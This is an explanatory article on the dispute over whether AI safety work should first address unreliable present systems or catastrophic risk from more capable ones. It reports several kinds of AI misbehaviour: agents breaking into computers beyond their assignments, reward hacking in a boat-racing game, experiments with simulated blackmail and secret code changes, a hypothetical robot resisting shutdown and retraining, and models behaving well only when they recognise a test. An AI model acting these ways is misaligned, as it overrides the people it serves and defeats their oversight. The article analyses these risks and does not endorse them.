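# Unreliable AI today or catastrophic AI later: the dispute over which risk should come first

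## What the dispute is about

People who work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about where safety effort should go first. Some would start with systems already in use, such as chatbots, coding assistants and automated decision tools, which can misread a situation and give a wrong answer or take a wrong action while someone relies on them. Others would start with more capable systems that might one day escape human control. The order matters because research time, money and lawmakers' attention are limited. Since about 2014, the question has divided people who otherwise share many worries about AI.

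*Present harm* is damage that AI systems already in use are causing or have caused. The British magazine Prospect's examples include job displacement, intellectual property theft and the spread of machine-made "slop" online. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance of very large and possibly irreversible damage from AI. It includes *existential risk*, the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

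Writers on both sides use these words loosely. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who warns of disaster, used "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably in an article. They found similar looseness in remarks by Aidan Gomez, an AI executive who criticises such warnings. Swoboda and colleagues use "existential" only for extinction, while the philosopher Toby Ord also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation or a dystopia with no way out.

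Swoboda and colleagues describe two routes to extinction. People could misuse AI or have an accident with it, for instance by using it to make a pathogen. Or AI systems could pursue goals that conflict with human interests and resist attempts to change them. The second route is the usual picture of *loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their intentions. Loss of control typically assumes systems at least as capable as people across a wide range of tasks, but misuse is possible without them.

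### Language models and agents

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. During training, a program has the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Those numbers, often many billions of them, come to hold statistical patterns of grammar, fact, style and argument. Developers then train the model further, on people's ratings of its answers and on tasks with checkable results, so that it produces useful replies as well as likely continuations.

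When a user types a question, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, usually one of the likeliest, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text. For example, "Paris" gets nearly all the probability after "The capital of France is". The basic procedure has no separate step that checks whether the finished sentence is true, which is one reason a model can describe an invented court case as fluently as a real one. A false statement that a language model presents as fact is called a *hallucination*.

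The *context window* is the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. It must hold the developer's instructions, the user's question, any supplied documents, the conversation so far and the reply in progress. Once a fact drops out of the window, it can no longer influence the answer unless the model also learned it in training. A larger window can hold more facts, but it does not guarantee that the model will use them better, because some may still have too little influence on the answer.

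An *agent* is an AI system that uses software tools to take a series of actions rather than only answering. It usually still relies on a language model producing tokens, some of which form commands, such as an instruction to run code or send a message. A surrounding program carries out the commands and puts the results back into the context window, and the model produces the next command. This loop runs until the task is finished or something stops it. An agent can therefore carry out a mistake before anyone has looked at it, whereas a chatbot's mistake does damage mostly when a person acts on it.

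Researchers often gauge agents by their *time horizon*, the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. A system with a 50% time horizon of four hours completes about half of the tasks that take such a person four hours. Its 80% horizon is shorter, because the system has to succeed more often.

### Context and reliability

The complaint that AI systems "don't understand context" covers at least three separate abilities, and a system can have one without the others.

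The most basic requirement for reliable AI is that it use the information in its input. Suppose a tenant pastes her lease into a chatbot and asks how much notice she has to give. A clause near the end requires sixty days, but the chatbot answers thirty because that is common in leases.

Understanding what a request leaves unstated is different from following its words. For example, a man might ask an assistant to book him the first flight home after a meeting that ends in the city centre at five o'clock. A 5:15 flight would match his request but be useless to him, because he needs time to get to the airport.

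An AI system can also exceed its authority. Suppose a woman asks an assistant with access to her email to draft a reply to her landlord, and the assistant sends it. The reply may be accurate and well judged in tone, but she authorised only the writing. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a system failed to register such a limit or registered it and went ahead anyway. Much of the argument over the agent incidents of 2026, in which AI systems hacked into computers outside their assignments, is about that difference.

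*Contextual understanding* refers to all three abilities together, and it describes performance only. One can test whether an assistant books a sensible flight without settling what, if anything, it understands. The word "understanding" is itself disputed. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, quoted in the Los Angeles Times piece *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), includes it among the "misleading anthropomorphic metaphors" that have accompanied AI research since its beginning.

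*Reliability* means behaving consistently, withstanding small changes, failing predictably and keeping failures mild. It differs from average accuracy. Suppose two programs each process 1,000 invoices and get 950 right, so both are 95% accurate. The first makes all fifty errors on handwritten invoices, makes the same errors on every run, even if the date format changes, and is never off by more than a few pence. Its owners can send the handwritten invoices to a clerk and let the program process the rest unsupervised. The second makes its errors on invoices of every kind, makes different ones when the date format changes, and occasionally pays a bill ten times over, so a sensible firm would not run it unsupervised.

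*Calibration*, the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right, helps for the same reason. When a well-calibrated system gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right, so a user knows which answers to check. This matters more for agents because errors accumulate over a long task. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and errors are independent and nothing catches them, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%.

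### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

The usual shorthand calls present failures "near-term" and catastrophe "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that this pair of labels mixes four distinctions:

- when the harm occurs, now or far in the future;
- how certain and well understood the harm is;
- how capable the AI system must be to cause it;
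- how severe the harm is, including how many people it affects.

Each is a matter of degree, and writers often switch between them without noticing, sometimes within a single definition. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite a 2017 example from the policy researcher Miles Brundage. He defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues mainly by capability, as those that arise or become much worse with far more advanced AI.

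Some important problems fall between the two definitions. Unfair decisions by today's algorithms might entrench inequality for generations, a distant and perhaps irreversible effect of a modest technology. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their own research roughly here, in the medium-to-long-term effects of fairly ordinary systems, and thought the field had neglected this area. Extinction through the misuse of AI also fits neither definition neatly, because it would be very severe and is quite uncertain but would not require a system that outthinks people.

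The four distinctions are related, though. People choosing what to work on will probably have to trade the scale of a possible harm against how well it is understood. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggested that this tension between severity and certainty is perhaps a central cause of the divide. They also pointed to moral disagreements that better evidence about AI would not resolve. Someone who believes that the worst-off should be helped first may choose to work on AI and social justice, however likely she thinks a catastrophe is.

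Timing has since become a poor way to tell the camps apart. Many who fear catastrophe reject the label "long-term" because their forecasts now run to years or a decade. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* forecasts that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, will begin within two to ten years. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that what people do over the next year will greatly affect the future, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, gave the US Congress "maybe a year" to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Newport, an opponent of this camp, acknowledged in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that the warnings from Anthropic employees in September 2026 were about the next few years.

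Catastrophe from AI remains a *speculative risk*, even when a forecast gives it a near date, because nobody has observed the causal path and its probability rests on argument rather than on how often it has happened. A columnist wrote in The Indian Express, in *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, that no empirical method exists for calculating the odds of extinction from an intelligence nobody has built. Someone can also doubt the date and still take the danger seriously. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims for AI, thought one of the September warnings exaggerated what AI is likely to do soon, but he still called it "disconcerting (and plausible)" in a passage reproduced by Talking Points Memo in *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*.

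People also disagree about AI's capabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the view that it is akin to a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They still expect AI to have large effects.

### From 2014 to 2026

The modern dispute took shape around 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how machines far more intelligent than people might threaten humanity. That year the physicist Stephen Hawking and several AI researchers also issued a public warning, as Brookings recounts in *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. Prunkl and Whittlestone collect several early replies. In 2015 the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about "overpopulation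 on Mars". In 2016 Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects, called the fear of existential risk "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". This was an early form of the *distraction argument*, the claim that concern about existential risk takes attention or resources from present harms. Later that year Oren Etzioni, another computer scientist, cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that Bostrom's case rested on the severity of the outcome and the need to prepare for it, not on superhuman AI arriving soon.

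In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on technological risk, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May. Its single sentence says that preventing human extinction by AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The short preamble acknowledges many "important and urgent risks from AI" and says the statement aims to make the most severe ones easier to discuss. Neither text ranks extinction above present harms, but many critics objected to the emphasis. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in Noema, called extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and warned that focusing on it could distract regulators from surveillance, disinformation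 and military misuse. It added that work on those problems could also lower the longer-term risk. Swoboda and colleagues record further replies from that year. An editorial in *Nature* complained that talk of doomsday let a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate, and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch asked for attention to known problems such as biased training data and the loss of privacy.

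The dispute intensified again in September 2026, after a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, replied with a version of the distraction argument. Prospect quotes him as writing that if regulation follows "a future fantasy", "we lose sight of where the real power lies". By late November, the psychologist Steven Pinker had joined the dispute with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), a long essay on the difference between AI safety and AI doom.

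Some researchers hold that the main danger of AI is that present systems misread context and fail unpredictably while people rely on them. Others hold that more capable systems could cause an irreversible catastrophe, and that this possibility deserves priority even though it is uncertain. A third group argues that nobody has to rank the two risks.

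## The view that unreliable systems are the main danger

People who put present systems first seldom lay out their case step by step, but most of them rely on something like this:

1. An AI system built by machine learning selects its output by how well it fits patterns in its training data.
2. A good fit with past data is not a grasp of the situation at hand.
3. The system will therefore fail in unfamiliar cases, and it will give little warning.
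4. Fluent text or a dazzling performance leads people to trust it anyway.
5. People have already put such systems where errors hurt, for instance in hospitals, cars and benefit offices.
6. The first job of AI safety is therefore to limit where and how people use them.

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, summed up this view by joking that the problem with machines is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". His department, UW CSE, repeated the remark in *Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

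### Machines that people think are cleverer than they are

Two years later, Alan Bundy, a professor of automated reasoning at the University of Edinburgh, gave a fuller version in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (Bundy, 2017). He blamed the mistaken idea that intelligence is a single scale and that machines are moving up it. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion, could do nothing else, not even move the pieces on a physical board. People who see a machine win at a difficult game assume that it is clever in other ways too, and then use it where it is incompetent. A medical program, for example, might recommend the wrong treatment for a disease outside its range. Bundy wanted designers to give each system a model of its own limits, so that it could warn users when a case fell outside them. Motherboard described his worry as "machine incompetence", a label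 that also fits the wider view that unreliable systems are the main danger.

Even a dumb machine can cause a catastrophe if someone gives it enough authority. Bundy thought that dumb machines threatened individuals rather than humanity, but he made an exception for the Strategic Defense Initiative, which Ronald Reagan proposed in 1983. Satellites would detect a Soviet missile launch and lasers would destroy the missiles within seconds, leaving no time for a person to intervene. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that the most likely result was a false alarm that would start a nuclear war. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack, but people had been there to overrule them.

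A reader of Communications of the ACM, which had published the article, complained that Bundy had judged the whole field by four narrow systems. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had already brought computer vision and speech recognition close to human performance on some tests. Later progress has supported that complaint. Bundy expected a "zoo" of specialised machines, but one language model can now write essays, computer code and mathematics. This breadth makes his point about trust more pressing, because someone who has watched a chatbot write good code can't see where its competence ends, the way everyone could with a chess program.

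Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College, wrote in *AI is dangerous, but not for the reasons you think*, published by Oxford University Press, that the real danger is "that we think computers are smarter than us". To show how this misplaced trust can go wrong, he used a random number generator to invent spending records in 100 categories for 1,000 imaginary people, half of whom had supposedly suffered heart attacks. By chance, the people without heart attacks "spent" more on small appliances and household paper products. With 100 unrelated categories and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, one would expect about five such flukes.

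A person would dismiss the idea that paper towels protect the heart, but a program that has only the numbers cannot rule out the pattern as implausible. Careless researchers make the same mistake, and a fresh sample would expose it. Smith worried about businesses and governments that act on such patterns without checking them because the algorithm is a black box.

Some of his other evidence is now out of date. He claimed that computers struggle to tell what "it" refers to in a sentence such as "I can't cut that tree down with that axe; it is too thick". Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer reported in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) that large language models by then often matched or beat people on standard tests of language understanding, but they warned that a high score need not show understanding.

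One example is BERT, an early language model. It did nearly as well as people on a test that involved reading a short argument and choosing which of two statements was consistent with it. Researchers then noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer. When they altered the test so that these clues no longer worked, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of random guessing. BERT had learned a shortcut that nobody could have detected from its original score.

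According to Mitchell and Krakauer, human understanding rests on concepts and on mental models of cause and effect. These models let people cope with new situations after seeing little data. In 2022, they thought AI systems largely lacked this ability, and they described the systems' brittleness, meaning unpredictable errors and poor generalisation, as a key sign of this.

### What Missy Cummings learned from driverless cars

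Missy Cummings, an engineer, spent two decades designing and testing unmanned systems before she advised the US road-safety regulator. Of the writers discussed here, she has developed the argument in the most detail, and she applies it to machines that can kill people. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) began with cognitive science's distinction between bottom-up and top-down reasoning. In bottom-up reasoning, a person builds a picture of the world from sensory information. In top-down reasoning, the person uses experience and expectation to fill in what the senses miss. For example, when snow hides part of a lane marking, a driver sees the visible pieces and infers where the rest must run.

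Cummings argued that machine learning supplies only the bottom-up half. An image-recognition program typically breaks a picture into edges, the transitions between light and dark, and learns from tens of thousands of labelled examples which arrangements of edges go with "tiger" or "stop sign". A small change to the image can then produce the wrong label. When one research team put four black and white stickers on a stop sign, a vision program classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

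Cummings sorts the demands of driving into four levels, each with more uncertainty than the one before:

| Level | What the driver does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Performs a practised action almost automatically | Keeping between the lane lines |
| Rule | Chooses and follows a stored procedure | Slowing down and stopping at a stop sign |
| Knowledge | Uses a mental model to fill a gap | Recognising a stop sign half hidden by leaves |
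| Expertise | Judges a case that no rule settles | Facing several road signs that conflict |

Computers can do very well at the skill level if their sensors work, and most driving takes place near the bottom of the table. A demonstration can therefore mislead, because a car may perform impressively on a sunny, well-marked road in Arizona without meeting a case from the upper levels. In Las Vegas in 2017, a lorry driver slowly backed towards a driverless shuttle and expected it to back up too, as a human driver would have done. The shuttle had no rule for this and could not reverse, so the two collided.

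Engineers usually respond to such failures by collecting more examples. Cummings doubted that this could ever be enough, because each new sensor or set of conditions requires more data. She also expected little from adding hand-written rules to machine learning, since rules are also inadequate when uncertainty is high.

Cummings measured the distance between a good demonstration and a usable product on NASA's nine-point scale of technology readiness. At level 6 a prototype works in a relevant environment, and at level 7 in a realistic one. In 2021 she put driverless cars at level 6, because they still could not cope reliably with rain, snow, low sun or faded road markings. She thought people had also overestimated the maturity of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had flown versions of the aircraft for more than fifty years, and people assumed that its new control software was as mature as the airframe.

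After her time at the regulator, Cummings applied these lessons to language models in IEEE Spectrum's *What self-driving cars tell us about AI risks*. Both technologies, she argued, use patterns in past data to estimate what should come next, a word in one case and a steering or braking command in the other. She drew five lessons from the road:

- Automation does not remove human error. It moves the error from the driver to the programmer, whose mistakes can lie hidden until a crash.
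- Failures are hard to foresee. Some cars brake hard for no obvious reason, and by May 2022 the regulator had received 758 complaints about this in two Tesla models.
- A probability estimate is not a judgement. In June 2022 a Cruise robotaxi stopped halfway through a left turn because its software wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn. The other car hit it.
- Models need maintenance. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into an articulated bus. Its software had estimated where the back of the bus would be from the dimensions of a normal bus.
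- One fault can disrupt a whole city. A group of 20 Cruise cars lost contact with their remote operators and caused a massive traffic jam.

The bus crash supports the argument less well than it seems to. The car's laser sensor had detected the bus correctly, but the software rejected the reading. Engineers can repair a fault like that without giving the car a deeper understanding of buses. Cummings linked automotive AI to at least 25 deaths in the United States by about 2023, but her count included driver-assistance systems as well as driverless cars. The total also does not show whether human drivers would have killed more or fewer people over the same distance.

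Cummings nevertheless opposes a ban on AI in vehicles and calls even a pause irresponsible. She wants regulators to define the conditions in which each system may operate and to issue permits accordingly. She is stricter about weapons. According to *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on the use of generative AI in operations, she has argued that generative AI should not control any weapon until people can model and predict its hallucinations.

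### Products that do not work

Many products sold as AI do not work reliably, and lawmakers often assume that they do without asking. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, call this the functionality assumption. Auditors of hiring software, for example, check that it selects people from different groups at similar rates, but they rarely check that it can identify good employees, and software that can't is useless even if it is fair.

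Raji and her co-authors took a database of more than 800 AI controversies, compiled with the help of journalists, and picked out 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had caused the harm. They sorted these failures by cause. Some tasks are impossible, such as detecting "criminality" from a face. Some products have engineering faults, as when Idaho built a formula for disability assistance after throwing out two-thirds of its records because of errors and nonsensical data. Others fail once people start using them, as when Google's search engine answered a question about what to do during a seizure with a list of things *not* to do. Some sellers also exaggerate what their products can do.

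An unreliable system can do much more harm when officials trust its results. After the BBC exposed cheating on English tests for foreign students in Britain, the testing company ran voice-recognition software over the recordings. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check these results, but it began cancelling visas without first seeking an expert opinion. About 12,500 people appealed, and 3,600 of them won.

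Raji and colleagues chose cases in which the technology had failed, so their collection shows how AI products fail but not how often. It does support their choice of remedy. Regulators have to weigh the benefits of a working product against its harms, but they can treat one that does not work like any other defective or falsely advertised product. The US Federal Trade Commission, for instance, can act against misleading claims without proving that the seller intended to deceive anyone.

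Raji and her co-authors also called fears of losing control of a highly intelligent agent "extremely premature". They reasoned that AI would have to work at all before it could be dangerous because it worked too well. They were judging the technology of 2022, and their argument leaves out systems that are capable enough to do serious damage but do not do what their operators asked.

### The argument in September 2026

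Fears of extinction returned to the news in September 2026, and so did this reply to them. In *The Danger Isn’t That AI Is Too Smart — It’s That It’s Stupid*, an essay that Random Lengths News reprinted, media scholar Nolan Higdon (2026) described AI as unintelligent software that people have recklessly put in charge of important decisions. He gave a good example of misplaced trust. A con artist claimed to play football for the San Francisco 49ers, and people who looked him up got an AI answer confirming it because he had spread the claim across the internet.

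Higdon is less convincing when he generalises. He writes that AI produces incorrect summaries about half the time, but he does not say which systems or what kind of text. He also takes the summer's agent break-ins as proof that AI cannot follow basic instructions, which is only one interpretation. But his proposal is close to Cummings's. He wants clear legal limits on where anyone may deploy the technology.

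The Live Science essay *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* grants that the best models are impressively good at writing, coding and mathematics, but argues that they remain unreliable at long-term planning, at keeping facts straight and in situations outside their training data. Its writer, who helped set up an AI institute at the University of Surrey, worries most about "incomplete intelligences" that people give the power to act and access to critical infrastructure. He also expects executives to mistake fluent text for dependable work and dismiss staff whose knowledge the software cannot replace.

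He also worries about the harm people could do with AI that works. One of the two near-term dangers he ranks highest is a cyberattack that uses AI against hospitals, banks or energy networks.

### Whether the argument depends on a lack of understanding

The strongest objection is that the argument starts from a false description of AI. The critic says that a model that writes working software must have some grasp of what it is doing, so a warning about its stupidity can be ignored. Higdon invites this reply by denying that AI is intelligent at all.

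Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey that asked 480 researchers in language processing whether a model trained only on text could ever, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. The researchers were almost evenly split, with 51% agreeing and 49% disagreeing. Sceptics held that a model learns the form of language from text but not its meaning. It can use the word "tickle", for example, without ever having felt one. Their opponents pointed to how well the models performed. Mitchell and Krakauer also left open the possibility that enormous systems of correlations might amount to a new, non-human kind of understanding.

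Later work has made it harder to flatly deny that language models understand anything. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) draw on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. They conclude that its findings, combined with a philosophical account of understanding, make the view that models merely imitate "increasingly untenable". They also find that, unlike people, models run several dissimilar mechanisms in parallel. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) cite evidence that some artificial neurons activate for specific concepts and that models contain circuits for multi-step reasoning. They reject simple arguments that machines cannot think, but accept that models and people differ.

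One problem is that people in the debate have no shared test for understanding. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that Mitchell and Krakauer's survey of the debate did not define understanding or explain how to evaluate it.

If models do understand in some sense, it is harder to argue that a system has no grasp of a situation because it only fits statistical patterns. A system that has learned to predict text may have formed an internal model of what the text describes. In that case, the way it was built is not enough to establish that it will fail in unfamiliar cases. Someone has to measure how often it fails and how much warning it gives.

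The other steps in the argument are still sound. A fluent answer can mislead whether or not any understanding lies behind it, and hospitals and benefit offices use the same software either way. Understanding does not guarantee reliability and is not required for it. Surgeons understand anatomy, but operating teams still count the swabs before they close a patient, and accountants rely on pocket calculators that understand nothing. Beckmann and Queloz's findings may even strengthen the case for caution, because if a model reaches its answers by unfamiliar means, its users will find it harder to guess from its successes where it will fail.

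The argument therefore depends on the claim that AI systems in high-stakes use fail too often, or too unpredictably, for the trust people place in them. This is a better claim than "AI is stupid" because evidence can support or undermine it. It is also riskier to hold, because it could be true of one product and false of another, and could stop being true as systems improve.

The argument also does not yet show that unreliable systems are the main danger. Its six steps give a good reason to restrict these systems, but none compares the harm they do with the harm that more capable ones might do. Bundy and Raji's group filled this gap by treating superhuman AI as remote or premature, judgements they made in 2017 and 2022. Anyone who still calls unreliability the main danger has to defend those judgements again for the systems of 2026.

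## The view that catastrophic risk should come first

People who put catastrophic risk first generally accept that today's systems make foolish mistakes. What they fear is competence: an AI system that understands its situation very well and uses that understanding for something its makers never wanted. Their case goes roughly as follows:

1. AI systems are becoming more capable quickly.
2. Systems that developers train to succeed at tasks can acquire aims the developers did not intend.
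3. A capable system with such aims would have reason to resist correction.
4. If it resisted successfully, the result could be irreversible.
5. Safeguards against this take years to build.
6. The work therefore has to start before anyone has observed the danger.

### How a system could come to resist its makers

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had sped up drastically since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

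Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic on 8 September set off that month's argument, described where this might lead in a television interview reported in Infobae's *Podría pasar el año que viene* (2026). In his example, someone tells an AI system to make itself stronger, and it rewrites its own code and becomes more capable. The person can then ask it to do this a thousand times, faster each time. Amodei claims only that such a process is starting. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls self-improving AI a research goal rather than an inevitability. If the process still needs people, capability could rise quickly, but the most alarming predicted dates would be too early.

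The second premise follows from how developers train AI. They reward successful behaviour instead of writing a system's aims into it line by line, and training strengthens whatever produced that behaviour. A system can therefore become good at what developers measure rather than what they want. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. They assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The program instead found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and rammed other boats, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

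Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* lists more recent Anthropic experiments in which leading models behaved worse, engaging in simulated blackmail, secretly changing code and assisting fraud. Anthropic describes these results as early warning signs. Experimenters set up such scenarios to look for bad behaviour, so the results show that models can act this way but not how often they would in ordinary use.

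People in this camp disagree about how single-minded a dangerous system would have to be. Amodei has criticised the "hidden assumption" that AI would be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". A reader in the LessWrong discussion *On the Adolescence of Technology* replied that this is a carefully argued conclusion rather than an assumption, and that a system with complicated preferences could still pursue them ruthlessly. The third premise may require only that an aim last long enough for the system to plan around it, which is more likely in an agent that works for weeks than in a chatbot that answers one question.

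The computer scientist Stuart Russell explains the third premise with a robot that has orders to fetch coffee. If the robot can work out that it can't fetch the coffee once it is off, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even without a fear of death. Like staying on, having money, computing power and spare copies of itself would help with almost any aim. The robot would also have a reason to resist retraining, because a version with new aims would no longer pursue its present ones.

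Such a system would also have reason to behave well while its makers were watching. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that models' awareness of being tested is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A model that can tell tests from real use is not necessarily deceiving anyone, but its good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of what it will do afterwards.

### Why this camp will not wait for an accident

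Engineers have made flying safe largely by learning from crashes. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the fleet, investigators traced the crashes to the flight-control software, and Boeing changed it. This method works because each crash does limited damage and people outside the aircraft can still withdraw the model from service. If people lost control of an AI system, the first serious failure could kill or disempower those who would otherwise investigate it, or the system could prevent them from shutting it down.

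People can still learn from smaller failures. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Coxon counts such events as "warning shots", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Amodei points out that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks a more capable group of agents with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe.

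Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at a non-profit that studies this danger, take less comfort from warning shots. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that engineers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to take over. Engineers must then apply what they learned to a system that could take over, and they may get only one attempt. The value of a warning shot therefore depends on whether strong systems fail in the same ways as weak ones.

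Another argument is that safety work needs a long lead time. According to Infobae, Coxon told NBC that if safe development takes ten years and competition leaves a company only two, the company will cut corners. On those figures, the safety work should have begun eight years ago. Waiting for proof of the danger would put the work further behind, and the remaining options would be to speed it up or delay the dangerous systems.

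Governments also need time. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. He therefore asks AI companies to set common standards voluntarily while legislators work on laws, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Amodei also identifies a limit to the argument for starting early, which is that early work can be wasted if the right systems to study don't exist yet. He thought the pause that campaigners asked for in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment, meaning how well their aims match what their makers intend, seemed to him like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria".

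He believes this has changed. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A sceptic could ask whether the models of 2026 will be too primitive to teach researchers much about those of 2029. The lead-time argument makes a good case that waiting is dangerous, but it cannot by itself identify which work will be useful.

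### Why misread context comes second

On this view, today's failures of context are real but tend to get corrected. The person who gets a bad answer complains, a court penalises the lawyer who cited an invented case, or customers move to another product. Developers can see what went wrong and have a commercial reason to fix it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a blog post highly critical of Anthropic, thezvi concedes that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems in practice, apart from their economic and social effects.

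Investors' attitudes give this argument some support. For *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) interviewed Mark Malek, an investment manager who was far more worried about operational and security failures than about the end of humanity. He cited CrowdStrike, a security firm that lost a large part of its market value after releasing a faulty software update. An analyst at the ratings agency S&P said that investors do not ask whether a company will end civilisation. Investors punish companies for failures that lose them money, but they could not react to human extinction, so markets put little pressure on companies to prevent it.

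Correction is much less dependable when the people harmed have little power. Britain cancelled the visas of foreign students after faulty voice analysis. The students had paid to take the English test, but switching to another test provider could not get their visas back. Those who won their appeals had already been harmed. Anyone who expects ordinary institutions to deal with present harms has to show that those institutions work for people like these students.

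The argument also depends on the forecast that, as AI systems improve, harm from misunderstanding should shrink while harm from misdirected competence should grow. Researchers could test this by giving successive models the same tasks, each with an unstated need and a limit on what the model may do. They would count how often a model failed to notice the limit and how often it recognised the limit and crossed it anyway.

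The forecast would gain support if newer models missed fewer limits but knowingly crossed as many or more. It would lose support if newer models misread their tasks as often as before, or if they became better at both recognising and respecting limits. To test it, researchers would need failure rates for comparable tasks and some measure of how bad each failure was. A count of incidents in the news would not be enough, because people are also using AI more and giving it harder work.

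Someone who accepts the third premise can dismiss good results by suggesting that the model behaved well only because it recognised the test. To keep the forecast testable, its supporters would have to state in advance what evidence of good behaviour they would accept.

### Where the people giving the warnings disagree

Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and "gambling with our lives". Superintelligence here means AI that far surpasses the best human minds. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the competitive pressure they were under, but he did not claim it was fake, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also told Mills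 that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. But in a follow-up included in Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, he called the risk from present models low. Coxon agreed and told CNN that the worst current models could do was hack into something and perhaps damage a lot of infrastructure.

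Others are far more pessimistic, or do not base their argument on a probability. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Geoffrey Hinton said in December 2024 that the chance of extinction within thirty years was 10% to 20%. He asked how many examples people knew of "a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent thing", and could name only a mother and her baby. Yoshua Bengio has said that even a 1% chance of such an outcome would be unacceptable.

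Amodei seems much more hopeful than Hubinger, his head of alignment science. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Both statements can be true, because Hubinger was forecasting what will happen and Amodei was describing what would happen if people chose well. Amodei's statement therefore offers little reassurance to anyone who doubts that people will choose well.

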